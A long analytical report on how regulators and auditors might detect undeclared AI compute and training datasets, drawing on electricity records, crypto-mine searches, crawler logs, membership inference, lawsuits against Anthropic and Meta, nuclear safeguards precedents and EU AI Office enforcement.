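A utility that has found a building full of computers still has to work out what they are for. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, and it drops sharply when the run stops after a fault. Power use for *inference*, the use of a finished model to answer requests, tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. Cryptocurrency miners run their machines steadily but often switch them off when electricity is expensive.

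Each of these differences has exceptions. A company that serves customers on several continents may have steady inference demand all day. Data centres can also agree to use less electricity at peak times, as miners do. Meters that record an average every 15 minutes smooth out the seconds-long power swings that are the most distinctive sign of training.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone would catch a determined cheat, but they think the measurements might work better if an inspector had temporary access to the operator's code. The inspector could then run known programs on the same chips to learn what their power use looks like. This is a rough judgement of feasibility with no measured error rate, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate how many innocent sites a test would flag. For now, a load pattern is weak evidence of what an operator is running, though it does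 give an auditor a reason to ask.

### The search for cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented case of governments looking for unregistered computing. Miners compete to solve mathematical puzzles for a reward, and electricity is their main running cost. They often keep their machines in shipping containers and move them where power is cheap. Truthout reports that small mines are often exempt from local permits, and that private contracts with utilities often hide the electricity use of larger ones.

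*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes how the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, looked for cryptocurrency mines. Its staff searched trade publications, company accounts, news articles and the internet. They also used mining companies' letters replying to questions from members of Congress.

The staff identified 137 sites but found a maximum electricity demand for only 101 of them. Those 101 sites had a combined demand of 10,275 MW. They had both a location and a capacity for just 52 sites, in 21 states. Koopmanschap and Barten give 10,275 MW as the total for all 137 sites, which is too low because it leaves out 36 of them.

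The 101 sites average 102 MW. This suggests that the search found mainly large mines, whose owners have investors and appear in the news. A 5 MW mine would be much less likely to turn up in these sources.

EIA also separately estimated the electricity used by US Bitcoin mining in 2023, using the University of Cambridge's worldwide figures. It assumed that the US share of mining was still 38%, as in January 2022, which gave a range of 25 to 91 TWh. If the 101 sites ran at 80% of their maximum, they would use about 70 TWh a year. This falls within the range, so the comparison cannot show whether the search missed any mines. If the upper figure is right, 21 TWh is unaccounted for, enough for 480 mines that each use 5 MW all year.

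Power-station records were more useful for cryptocurrency mines with their own supply. The EIA already collects reports from nearly every American power station. At five small stations in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply in 2021, when miners moved in, and the stations began using a larger share of their electricity on site. An auditor could look for the same change without already knowing about a mine, although any other new industrial user could also cause it.

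### The court case over the mining survey

EIA wanted to replace these estimates with mandatory monthly reports. In January 2024 it got emergency approval to run a survey without the usual public consultation. Rowe (2024) reported that the survey covered 82 mining companies. The first answers were due on 23 February.

The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued the day before the deadline, and the judge halted the survey the next day. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), he found that the government's facts probably fell far short of justifying an emergency. EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, but the miners said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The judge called EIA's estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not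 grossly misleading".

EIA withdrew the survey three days later. The *Notice of Agreement* (2024) settled the case on 1 March without any admission of wrongdoing and required EIA to destroy the answers it had already received. EIA could try again only after a 60-day public consultation. By April 2026 it had not tried again to survey miners, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The order was temporary. The court upheld the objection to the emergency procedure but never ruled on whether EIA may require miners to report. A regulator planning a similar survey of AI computing would do better to test the form on a few companies first and allow time for consultation, even though this gives owners several months' warning.

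### How Malaysia's utility found illegal mines

Malaysia's main electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, could find mines more easily because many miners were stealing electricity. In November 2025 the energy ministry told parliament that the company had identified 13,827 premises used for illegal mining since 2020 and had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion).

Part of the method is to install meters at the local substations that supply each neighbourhood. The company can then compare the electricity leaving a substation with the total on its customers' meters:

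unexplained loss = electricity supplied − electricity billed − normal losses in the cables

If a substation supplies 2,000 kW, customers' meters add up to 1,850 kW and the cables normally lose 50 kW, the remaining 100 kW is probably going to someone who has bypassed or altered a meter. Inspectors can then check the buildings on that line. The company also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises, which helps if the same people rent another building.

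The losses average about 333,000 ringgit per premises. At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kWh, that would buy a continuous 84 kW for a year, so the company was finding sites far smaller than a satellite search could. But the balance detects only stolen electricity, so a hidden data centre that paid its bills would leave no unexplained loss. Nobody knows how many illegal mines the company has missed.

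### Compliance with energy reporting

A legal duty to report makes honest customers easier to find. Since 2024, the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report. In its assessment of the first reporting round, the European Commission estimated that little more than a third of the data centres it expected to report had done so.

This figure depends on the Commission's estimate of how many data centres should have reported. Even if that estimate was a quarter too high, the response rate was still under half. Because so many sites are missing from the database, an auditor can infer very little about an owner's intentions from a site's absence.

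The United States had no comparable duty in early December 2026, but several were being developed. In March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked 196 companies to report on at least one data centre each, so a company with ten could choose which to describe. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), EIA told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey once the pilots ended.

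EIA proposed that survey on 27 November, this time with a consultation. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that about 1,400 respondents would have to answer each year. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) adds that the survey would start in 2027 and cover separate computing areas inside larger buildings. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, which would avoid much of the uncertainty that the EU rule creates about neighbouring buildings.

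A bill in Congress would require AI data centres above 50 MW to file yearly environmental reports and would penalise operators who fail to do so. A 2024 version left reporting voluntary (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

| US measure | Minimum size | Who reports | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA data-centre survey | 1 MW | Data centres | Proposed; comments due by 26 January 2027 |
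| Register of large electricity users, including in the PJM grid in the eastern states | 50 MW | Utilities | Approved by the federal energy regulator |
| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act | Above 50 MW | Operators of AI data centres | Before Congress |

The 50 MW measures would miss sites that can train models above every compute threshold now in force. With a PUE of 1.3, a site just under 50 MW could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in a little over three months. A site just under 1 MW could run about 590 H100s and would need 16 months to reach 10²⁵.

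One advantage of the register for an auditor is that the utility does the reporting, so a data centre's owner cannot keep the site off it simply by ignoring a form. EIA's survey, by contrast, can reach only the data centres that EIA already knows about.

### The turbines at Colossus

A site that generates its own electricity may be missing from a utility's records, or may look much smaller in them than it is. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was supplying 150 MW to Colossus, xAI's data centre, enough for about 89,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.3. The site's stated capacity of 200,000 GPUs would need about 340 MW at the same rate. Gas turbines on the site could supply the difference.

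The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, commissioned a flight over the site at the end of March, and the photographs showed 35 turbines. The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines and calls the rest a clear violation. This oversimplifies the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether temporary turbines needed a permit at all.

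The county health department, which issues air permits, initially said it did not regulate portable turbines that stayed for less than 364 days. xAI said its temporary units complied with all applicable laws. The law centre replied that federal law requires a permit for turbines of this size however long they stay.

The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the turbines were on and that xAI was storing the others. The law centre then released thermal images in which 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. The images are strong evidence against the mayor's figure for the day of the flight, since a turbine in storage should be no warmer than its surroundings. They do not show how much electricity each turbine was producing or how many ran on other days.

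xAI began removing turbines after the complaints, and in July 2025 the health department approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in a new rule that the exemption for portable engines does not cover turbines like these. That supports the campaigners' reading of the law, although it came after the department had issued its permit.

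A similar dispute followed in April 2026, when the civil-rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, alleging that it was running turbines without a permit at another data centre, in Mississippi (*The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*). A missing permit can therefore mean that a site has no generators, that the owner claims an exemption, or that the owner has ignored the rule.

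### What electricity records leave out

On-site generation is common enough to distort a search of utility records. Eleven mining operators in New York had a total demand of 7.7 TWh and met 1.6 TWh of it with their own generators, according to a draft state report cited by the Congressional Research Service. An auditor who checked only utility records would have missed about a fifth of their consumption. The share could grow, because another bill in Congress would require data centres above 50 MW to generate all their own electricity.

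Generators need fuel, so the auditor can look at gas bills or fuel deliveries instead. At 40% efficiency, producing 5 MW continuously takes about 28,000 cubic metres of natural gas or 30,000 litres of diesel a day. Delivering that much diesel would take roughly one large tanker lorry a day, which neighbours and suppliers would notice. A gas pipeline would attract less attention, but the gas company would meter the supply. A 100 kW generator needs only about 600 litres of diesel a day, which a farm or building site might also use.

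Utility records can miss computing in shared buildings. If one meter serves a 5 MW data centre with twenty tenants, the utility has a single customer and cannot tell that one tenant has 300 H100s. The landlord may meter each tenant separately for billing, so the auditor should ask for those readings. Industrial demand can also hide computing. If a factory that normally uses 20 MW adds 1 MW of chips, its consumption rises by 5%, which could easily be an ordinary change in production. Old factories are also attractive sites because they may already have a large grid connection. Two of the largest American cryptocurrency mines are at a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and each can require up to 500 MW.

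Even when a utility or grid operator has the right figures, outsiders may not be able to see them. In 2026 ERCOT audited more than 400 data-centre projects in Texas, asking over 250 questions about electricity, water and other matters. Developers of 95% of the projects responded. By early December, only six projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

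ERCOT thought companies might worry about revealing their exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead. It still planned to let developers decide, and the state will not release a list of the projects that refuse. An outside auditor will therefore get statewide totals and figures from a few volunteers, while ERCOT has answers from nearly all the projects it asked.

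## Finding undeclared datasets

Storing a dataset takes very little electricity and no dedicated building. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of plain text take up 60 TB, which fits on three large hard disks that together draw about 30 watts. Anyone with access and a fast network connection can copy the data overnight without removing the original. An auditor therefore can't track datasets by material balance, as inspectors did for uranium.

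Size is also a poor guide to a dataset's importance, so an auditor who looked only for large stores of data would miss important ones. The 61 billion tokens that took one of the European Commission's example models past 10²³ FLOP would fit on a memory stick. A million books of 100,000 words each would take up roughly half a terabyte, which is small compared with a crawl of the web, but developers prize books because the writing is good.

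### What the EU's training-content summary must contain

The closest thing to a public register of training data is the summary that the EU requires from providers of general-purpose models. They have to follow a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, but the detail varies a great deal with the source of the data:

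| Data | What the provider must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| All text together | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact amount and the mix of sources |
| Free public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type | The names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | That licences exist, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video | Who granted them, and for what |
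| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Data scraped from websites | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual works |
| Users' data | Which products it came from | How much there was |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it, and a description of any others | How much there was |

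The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000, so the declared size is almost useless for checking an estimate of training compute. Under the 3% rule, a provider that used 34 public datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up only 2.9% of the total. If the public text came to 10 trillion tokens, the cut-off would be 300 billion. Two million books would contain about 260 billion, so a provider that classed them as a public dataset could describe them in general terms without naming the collection. The Commission does forbid providers from splitting a dataset to get below the cut-off.

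Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% of the domains they scraped or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a small company and a large one each scrape 200,000 domains, the large one must list 20,000 and the small one 1,000. The concession depends on company size, so a start-up with a huge dataset still gets it. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary.

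A company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added. If the company doesn't name the original model, a lineage test may identify that model and lead the auditor to its summary. The template doesn't require anything about data that a model only looks up while answering questions, or about data that the provider holds but hasn't used for training.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it supervises the duty "without performing a work-by-work assessment", so an author will not learn from these checks whether a model was trained on a particular novel.

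### How many summaries exist

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller providers and a similar document from Microsoft. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. By then, the AI Office had sent its formal requests to providers without summaries.

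The figure of 46 is preliminary and may be too high. Providers may use one summary for several models, and the lab at Trinity College Dublin found some summaries only by chance. Its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes, for example, that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna trained on the same data, OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary.

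The same post, from August, reports that no provider had listed the domains it scraped, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated editions. Naming the edition would have let outsiders look up the pages it contains.

The lab also grades each summary, but a good grade doesn't show that the summary is complete. Bria AI's summary for its Bria 3.2 model got an A for usefulness while disclosing very little, because the company said it had used only licensed data, and the template asks for few details about licensed data. The evaluators had only the summary, not the data itself, so they could not tell whether the company's statement was true.

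### Comparing website logs with declarations

When a program downloads a page, the website's server normally records the time, the amount of data, the program's internet address, and the name the program gives itself, called its *user agent*. Anthropic, for example, calls its training crawler ClaudeBot. An auditor can collect logs from many websites, pick out the visits by a provider's declared crawlers, and add up what they downloaded from each domain. If some visits fall outside the declared period, or the provider's list omits one of the domains with the most downloads, the auditor can ask the provider to explain the discrepancy. Until providers publish their lists of domains, auditors can compare only the crawler names and dates.

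Most website visitors are hard to identify. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their university over about 40 days. Of the 19,250 user agents they counted, only 405 belonged to known bots, which made 42% of the visits. The other visits came from people and from programs that did not identify themselves. OpenAI's GPTBot downloaded 0.25 GB and ClaudeBot 0.09 GB, so an auditor would need logs from a very large number of websites to account for a dataset of many terabytes.

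Any program can give GPTBot as its user agent, so the auditor should check whether the visit came from the company's own network. Kim and colleagues attribute some apparent rule-breaking by well-behaved bots to impostors. A company can also hide its visits by presenting its crawler as an ordinary browser and renting IP addresses from someone else.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed how to identify some of these disguised scrapers. They set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visiting program a different version of the facts. One program might read that a person came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information had probably come through the program that received that version.

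The method worked for 18 of the chatbots. Six repeated facts that the researchers had given only to visitors posing as ordinary browsers, and ten repeated facts given to search engine crawlers. Moonshot AI's Kimi seemed to rotate through a long list of browser names. Searching logs for declared crawler names would therefore miss much of the copying. The chatbots' answers came from live web searches, so they don't show what any company used for training.

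A developer can also obtain a website's text without visiting the site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) includes CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, in its list of 63 AI-related user agents because AI companies often use the archive. A visit by ClaudeBot proves that Anthropic downloaded a page but not that a model was trained on it, since developers discard much of what they collect.

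### Membership inference

If the logs are inconclusive, an auditor can use *membership inference* on the finished model to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than new text, so the auditor calculates a score from the model's predictions and treats every text above some cut-off as a member of the training set. Calculating the score requires the probability that the model assigned to each token. Many chatbots return only words, so the auditor may have to ask the developer for the probabilities.

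*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests work on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer has published all the training data. It compared texts from nine parts of that data with similar texts that were not in the training data. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

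The best of the 15 tests that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68. It was one of the simplest, comparing how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Tests that learn from labelled examples did no better, and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off.

An AUC of 0.68 is too low for testing single texts. If the scores for training texts and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts will find only about 16% of the training texts. A publisher that tested 10,000 articles would get about 500 false matches even if the model had trained on none of them. Text from pre-training, the first and largest stage, was even harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.59. Small sets of curated mathematics problems were the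 easiest to detect, so a dataset's size matters less for detection than its type.

### When the comparison texts are wrong

Many earlier tests seemed to work better than they did. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017, which the models were trained on, with text from after 2023, which they were not. A program could separate the two groups by looking for mentions of recent events, without any information about the model.

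Shi and colleagues matched their groups of seen and unseen texts by date, quality and vocabulary where they could, and removed unseen texts that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. A simple program with no access to the model then got an average AUC of 0.50 on these texts, which is good evidence that the wording alone did not reveal which group a text belonged to. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUCs of the tests that used the model shifted by up to 0.42. An upward shift that large would make a worthless test look excellent by raising its AUC from 0.50 to 0.92.

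An auditor can seldom match texts this carefully. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a developer trained a model on its 2022 articles. Articles published after the model's release mention different people and events, while unpublished drafts from 2022 have the right date but have not been edited. Before relying on a test, the auditor should at least check whether a program without access to the model can tell the two groups of texts apart. If it can, a positive test result may come from differences between the groups rather than from training.

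### Dataset inference

*Dataset inference* asks whether a developer trained on a whole collection, and combines many weak scores to find out. The auditor takes a sample of the collection and a sample of comparable texts that the model cannot have seen, and checks whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain. The AUCs for the best test on OLMo 2 give a rough idea of how many texts this takes:

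| Stage of training | AUC for one text | Training texts found, if 5% of unseen ones are wrongly flagged | Texts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.59 | 9% | 430 |
| Mid-training | 0.78 | 29% | 40 |
| Post-training | 0.67 | 15% | 120 |

The last two columns again assume bell curves of equal width. The number of texts is how many an auditor would need for a 95% chance of detecting a collection the developer had used, with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. A collection of a few hundred articles could therefore be large enough to test, even though the result for any one article would mean very little.

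The false-alarm rate holds only if the two groups are alike. Suppose the model predicts the suspect collection slightly better because its style is plainer, and this raises the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 430 texts in each group, the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.1% to about 5%. With 10,000 in each, a false alarm is almost certain. More data reduces random error but makes the test more sensitive to small differences in style, so a highly statistically significant result can still be wrong.

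### Planted markers

A website owner can avoid the matching problem by choosing at random what to publish. For example, the owner writes 1,000 nonsense sentences, publishes one at random on the website and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the owner compares how well it predicts each sentence. If the model has never seen the published sentence, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it predicts that sentence best. All the sentences have the same date and style, so the owner knows the false-positive rate in advance.

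The developer only has to give access to the model's probabilities, but the owner has to plant the marker before the developer collects the page, so the method can't detect the use of pages copied earlier. A marker sentence that appears once among trillions of tokens will probably leave no measurable trace. Repeating it on hundreds of pages would help, but developers commonly remove duplicates and nonsense before training, and might remove the marker while keeping the articles around it. Failing to detect the marker is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use the site.

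### Cryptographic records of training data

A developer that wants to be able to prove what data it used can make a record before training starts. It calculates a cryptographic fingerprint for each document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code is left, which it gives to the regulator. The developer can later prove that a document is on the list by showing one fingerprint from each round of pairing. For a billion documents, this takes about 30 fingerprints, or roughly a kilobyte. If the developer also sorted the list, it can prove that a document is absent by showing the two adjacent entries it would have fallen between.

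The record may not list all the data the developer used, so an inspector would still have to repeat parts of the training run. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals between saved copies of the model, and the developer used undeclared data in 1% of them. The inspector would need to repeat about 300 randomly chosen intervals for a 95% chance of including at least one that used undeclared data. That is 3% of the run, or 3×10²³ FLOP for a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, which would take 1,000 H100s nine days.

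This requires far more cooperation than the other methods, because the developer has to keep the data, the program and the saved copies and let an inspector access them. Changing even a comma produces a different fingerprint, so a developer that trained on one edition of a book could truthfully prove that another edition was absent.

### The Anthropic and Meta book collections

The best evidence of undeclared datasets so far has come from lawsuits. In American civil cases, a procedure called *discovery* requires each side to give the other relevant documents and to make staff available for questioning under oath. Authors who sued Anthropic and Meta used it to obtain the companies' internal records.

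Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. They alleged that the company had downloaded millions of pirated books from the "shadow libraries" LibGen and PiLiMi to build a "central library", according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Judge Alsup considered this library separately from model training, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025). He ruled that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally (JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026)), but the ruling did not protect Anthropic's pirated copies.

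Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026)). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have since appealed against the approval. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* reports that the settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries. This requirement implies that the company had the files, but an outsider cannot confirm that every copy is gone.

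The records in the Meta case showed that the company both possessed the books and used them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up because this was harder than expected. It then downloaded books from shadow libraries through a file-sharing network and used them to train several versions of its Llama model. The Authors Guild, which represents writers and is not neutral, quotes a Meta employee's message that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

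In June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the 13 plaintiffs' books was fair use, so it did not need their permission. He did not decide whether Meta broke the law by uploading pirated books to other users while downloading them. The court is scheduled to hear arguments on that question in February 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc*. The plaintiffs asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal the fair-use ruling early, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

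### Documents against statistical tests

In the Meta case, the company's own records showed that it had used the plaintiffs' books to train Llama. Tests of the model alone could have suggested otherwise. According to McDermott Will & Emery, testers never got Llama to reproduce more than 50 tokens from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Meta had trained Llama to avoid reproducing certain text, so failure to extract a book was not good evidence that the book was missing from the training data.

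Membership inference does not require the model to recite anything, but it would have given much weaker evidence than the documents. At the error rates for pre-training text, a positive result is only about twice as likely for a text the model trained on as for one it didn't. Dataset inference on a few thousand of the books could have been more convincing if someone had found similar books that Meta had not downloaded. That would have been hard, because shadow libraries try to collect everything.

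Outsiders can test any model that reveals its probabilities, within days and without going to court. Legal discovery takes years and requires a plaintiff with a claim, who usually needs some reason to suspect the company first. A positive test could help provide that reason.

In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab examined summaries that included none of the datasets then involved in lawsuits over AI training. This may not be a violation, because companies may have trained their newer models on other data, and older models don't need a summary until August 2027. Still, the public learned about these book collections from lawsuits rather than from the EU's reporting rules.

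### Data that nobody has trained on

A dataset that its owner has never used for training leaves no trace in any model, so membership inference, dataset inference and planted markers will miss it. The EU summary and a cryptographic record of training would correctly omit it. Website logs might show some of the downloads, but only if the owner scraped the data under a recognisable name. If the owner bought the data, a data-broker register may list the seller but not its customers.

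Even legal discovery may not cover a dataset that a company holds but has not used. Judge Alsup considered Anthropic's library separately from its training, so the company's possession of the books was relevant whether or not it trained on them. Judge Chhabria declined to consider separately any books that Meta had downloaded but not used, because he found that the ultimate purpose of all the downloads was training. Under his approach, the plaintiffs had less reason to ask which files were unused.

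Data that a developer has rewritten is nearly as hard to find. Most membership tests depend on exact wording, so a developer could evade them by having one model paraphrase a collection and training another on the result. The summary should describe the paraphrases as synthetic data and name the model that wrote them, if that model is on the market, but a reader might not learn which books or messages they came from. To find the original collection, an auditor would need access to the company's storage, an invoice from the collection's supplier, or an employee who has seen the files.

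## Legal demands, cloud records, insiders and inspections

A regulator that can demand documents doesn't need to infer a dataset from a model's predictions or a chip count from an electricity meter. But most such powers apply only to companies that the rules already cover. The operator of a 450 kW data centre in the EU does not have to file an energy report, and a company that owns 5,000 H100s but has never released a model is not a model provider, so either could legally ignore a regulator's request for documents.

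The same problem arises with models. Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". A company might reply that its model took 8×10²² FLOP to train, below the level at which the Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose. To press its demand, the Commission would need evidence from outside the company, such as a cloud invoice or an estimate of training compute based on the model's size and data.

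Laws with no size threshold can help in auditing small holdings. US export controls apply even to a single restricted chip, and exporters have to keep their records for five years. An American investigator can therefore ask for the paperwork on one eight-chip server, even though no AI law requires anyone to declare the server.

### Small quantities protocols

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the *small quantities protocol* for states with hardly any nuclear material. It spares them most of the work of a safeguards agreement, the treaty that allows the IAEA to inspect. A state qualified if it had no material in a nuclear facility and its total holdings were below certain limits, including 1 kg of plutonium and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The uranium limit was generous, because the IAEA treats 10 tonnes as roughly the amount from which a state might be able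 to make a bomb.

The original protocol suspended all inspections and most reporting, including the initial report of a state's nuclear material. As a result, the IAEA could not check a state's claim that it was below the limits and so qualified, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

The IAEA's Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a new version. States with the new protocol must submit an initial report and accept inspections. A state that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies for the protocol.

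The Board could not impose the change, because each state with the old protocol had to agree to it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 86 states had the new version and 13 had the old one on 30 June 2025. Six states, including Saudi Arabia, had amended or given up the old protocol in the previous twelve months. In June 2026, the EU (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*) and the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (*Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026) urged the states that still had the old protocol to change.

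Even with inspections, the IAEA is careful about claiming completeness. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. For another 92, it concluded this only for the material they had declared. The remaining 15 still had the old protocol, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about such states, though this is not an accusation.

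A regulator could treat small AI holdings as the new protocol treats small nuclear ones. The holder would file one short declaration and accept the possibility of a visit, but would not have to report regularly. None of the compute or energy thresholds now in force works this way. The regulator would do best to include the right to visit from the start, since the IAEA gave up such a right in 1974 and has spent two decades trying to recover it.

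### The AI Office's requests of August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an official in March as saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming in these dialogues, but that larger ones hesitated to share information, even through the mandatory summary of training data.

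The formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests later that month, probably on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he may well have seen the letters, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

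Accounts also differ on how many companies had failed to publish a training summary. Mondaq says more than 30 recipients had failed to do so. But a Commission spokesman, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, gave that figure as the total for two groups of requests. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). So the number asked about missing summaries is probably closer to 20.

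The recipients had to reply. Much of the confusion about this comes from the letters' title, "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that the AI Office can send a "simple" request about certain AI *systems*, and the company may ignore it. These letters concerned *models*, and under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested". Companies that refuse, or give incomplete or misleading answers, risk a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover if their turnover exceeds €500 million.

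The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The requests may have had some effect, since the number of training summaries on the AI Accountability Lab's list roughly doubled between early August and early December. But some of the added summaries are for new models, and the lab may have found others that already existed.

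Article 91 is much better suited to correcting a known provider's records than to finding an unknown provider. Complaints from companies that build on other people's models have a similar limit, because the European Commission accepts them only about models already on the EU market. The Commission's scientific panel can ask it to send a request, but the panel also needs to know which provider to ask about.

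A provider could also give a false answer. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their compute. This would take staff, and Agence Europe reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

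### What cloud companies know about their customers

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with a company that has no particular reason to falsify them. Banks have to verify who their customers are, and Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should do the same for customers who rent very large amounts of computing. The cloud company would check the customer's registration documents, identify the customer's ultimate owner, and report unusually large users to the government.

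In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when one of them trained a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later.

Identity checks also help auditors add up the compute used in a training run that a developer has split between several companies with the same owner. Without ownership information, the companies' invoices would look like those of unrelated customers.

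Cloud companies can provide a good deal of information without opening a customer's files:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who pays, and which accounts share an owner | Who controls the payer, if it is a shell company |
| Chip-hours, by type of chip | The most computing the customer could have done | Whether the chips trained a model |
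| Amount of traffic between servers | Whether many chips worked on one job | What the job was |
| Amount of traffic to and from the internet | Whether the customer was probably serving many users | What the users asked |

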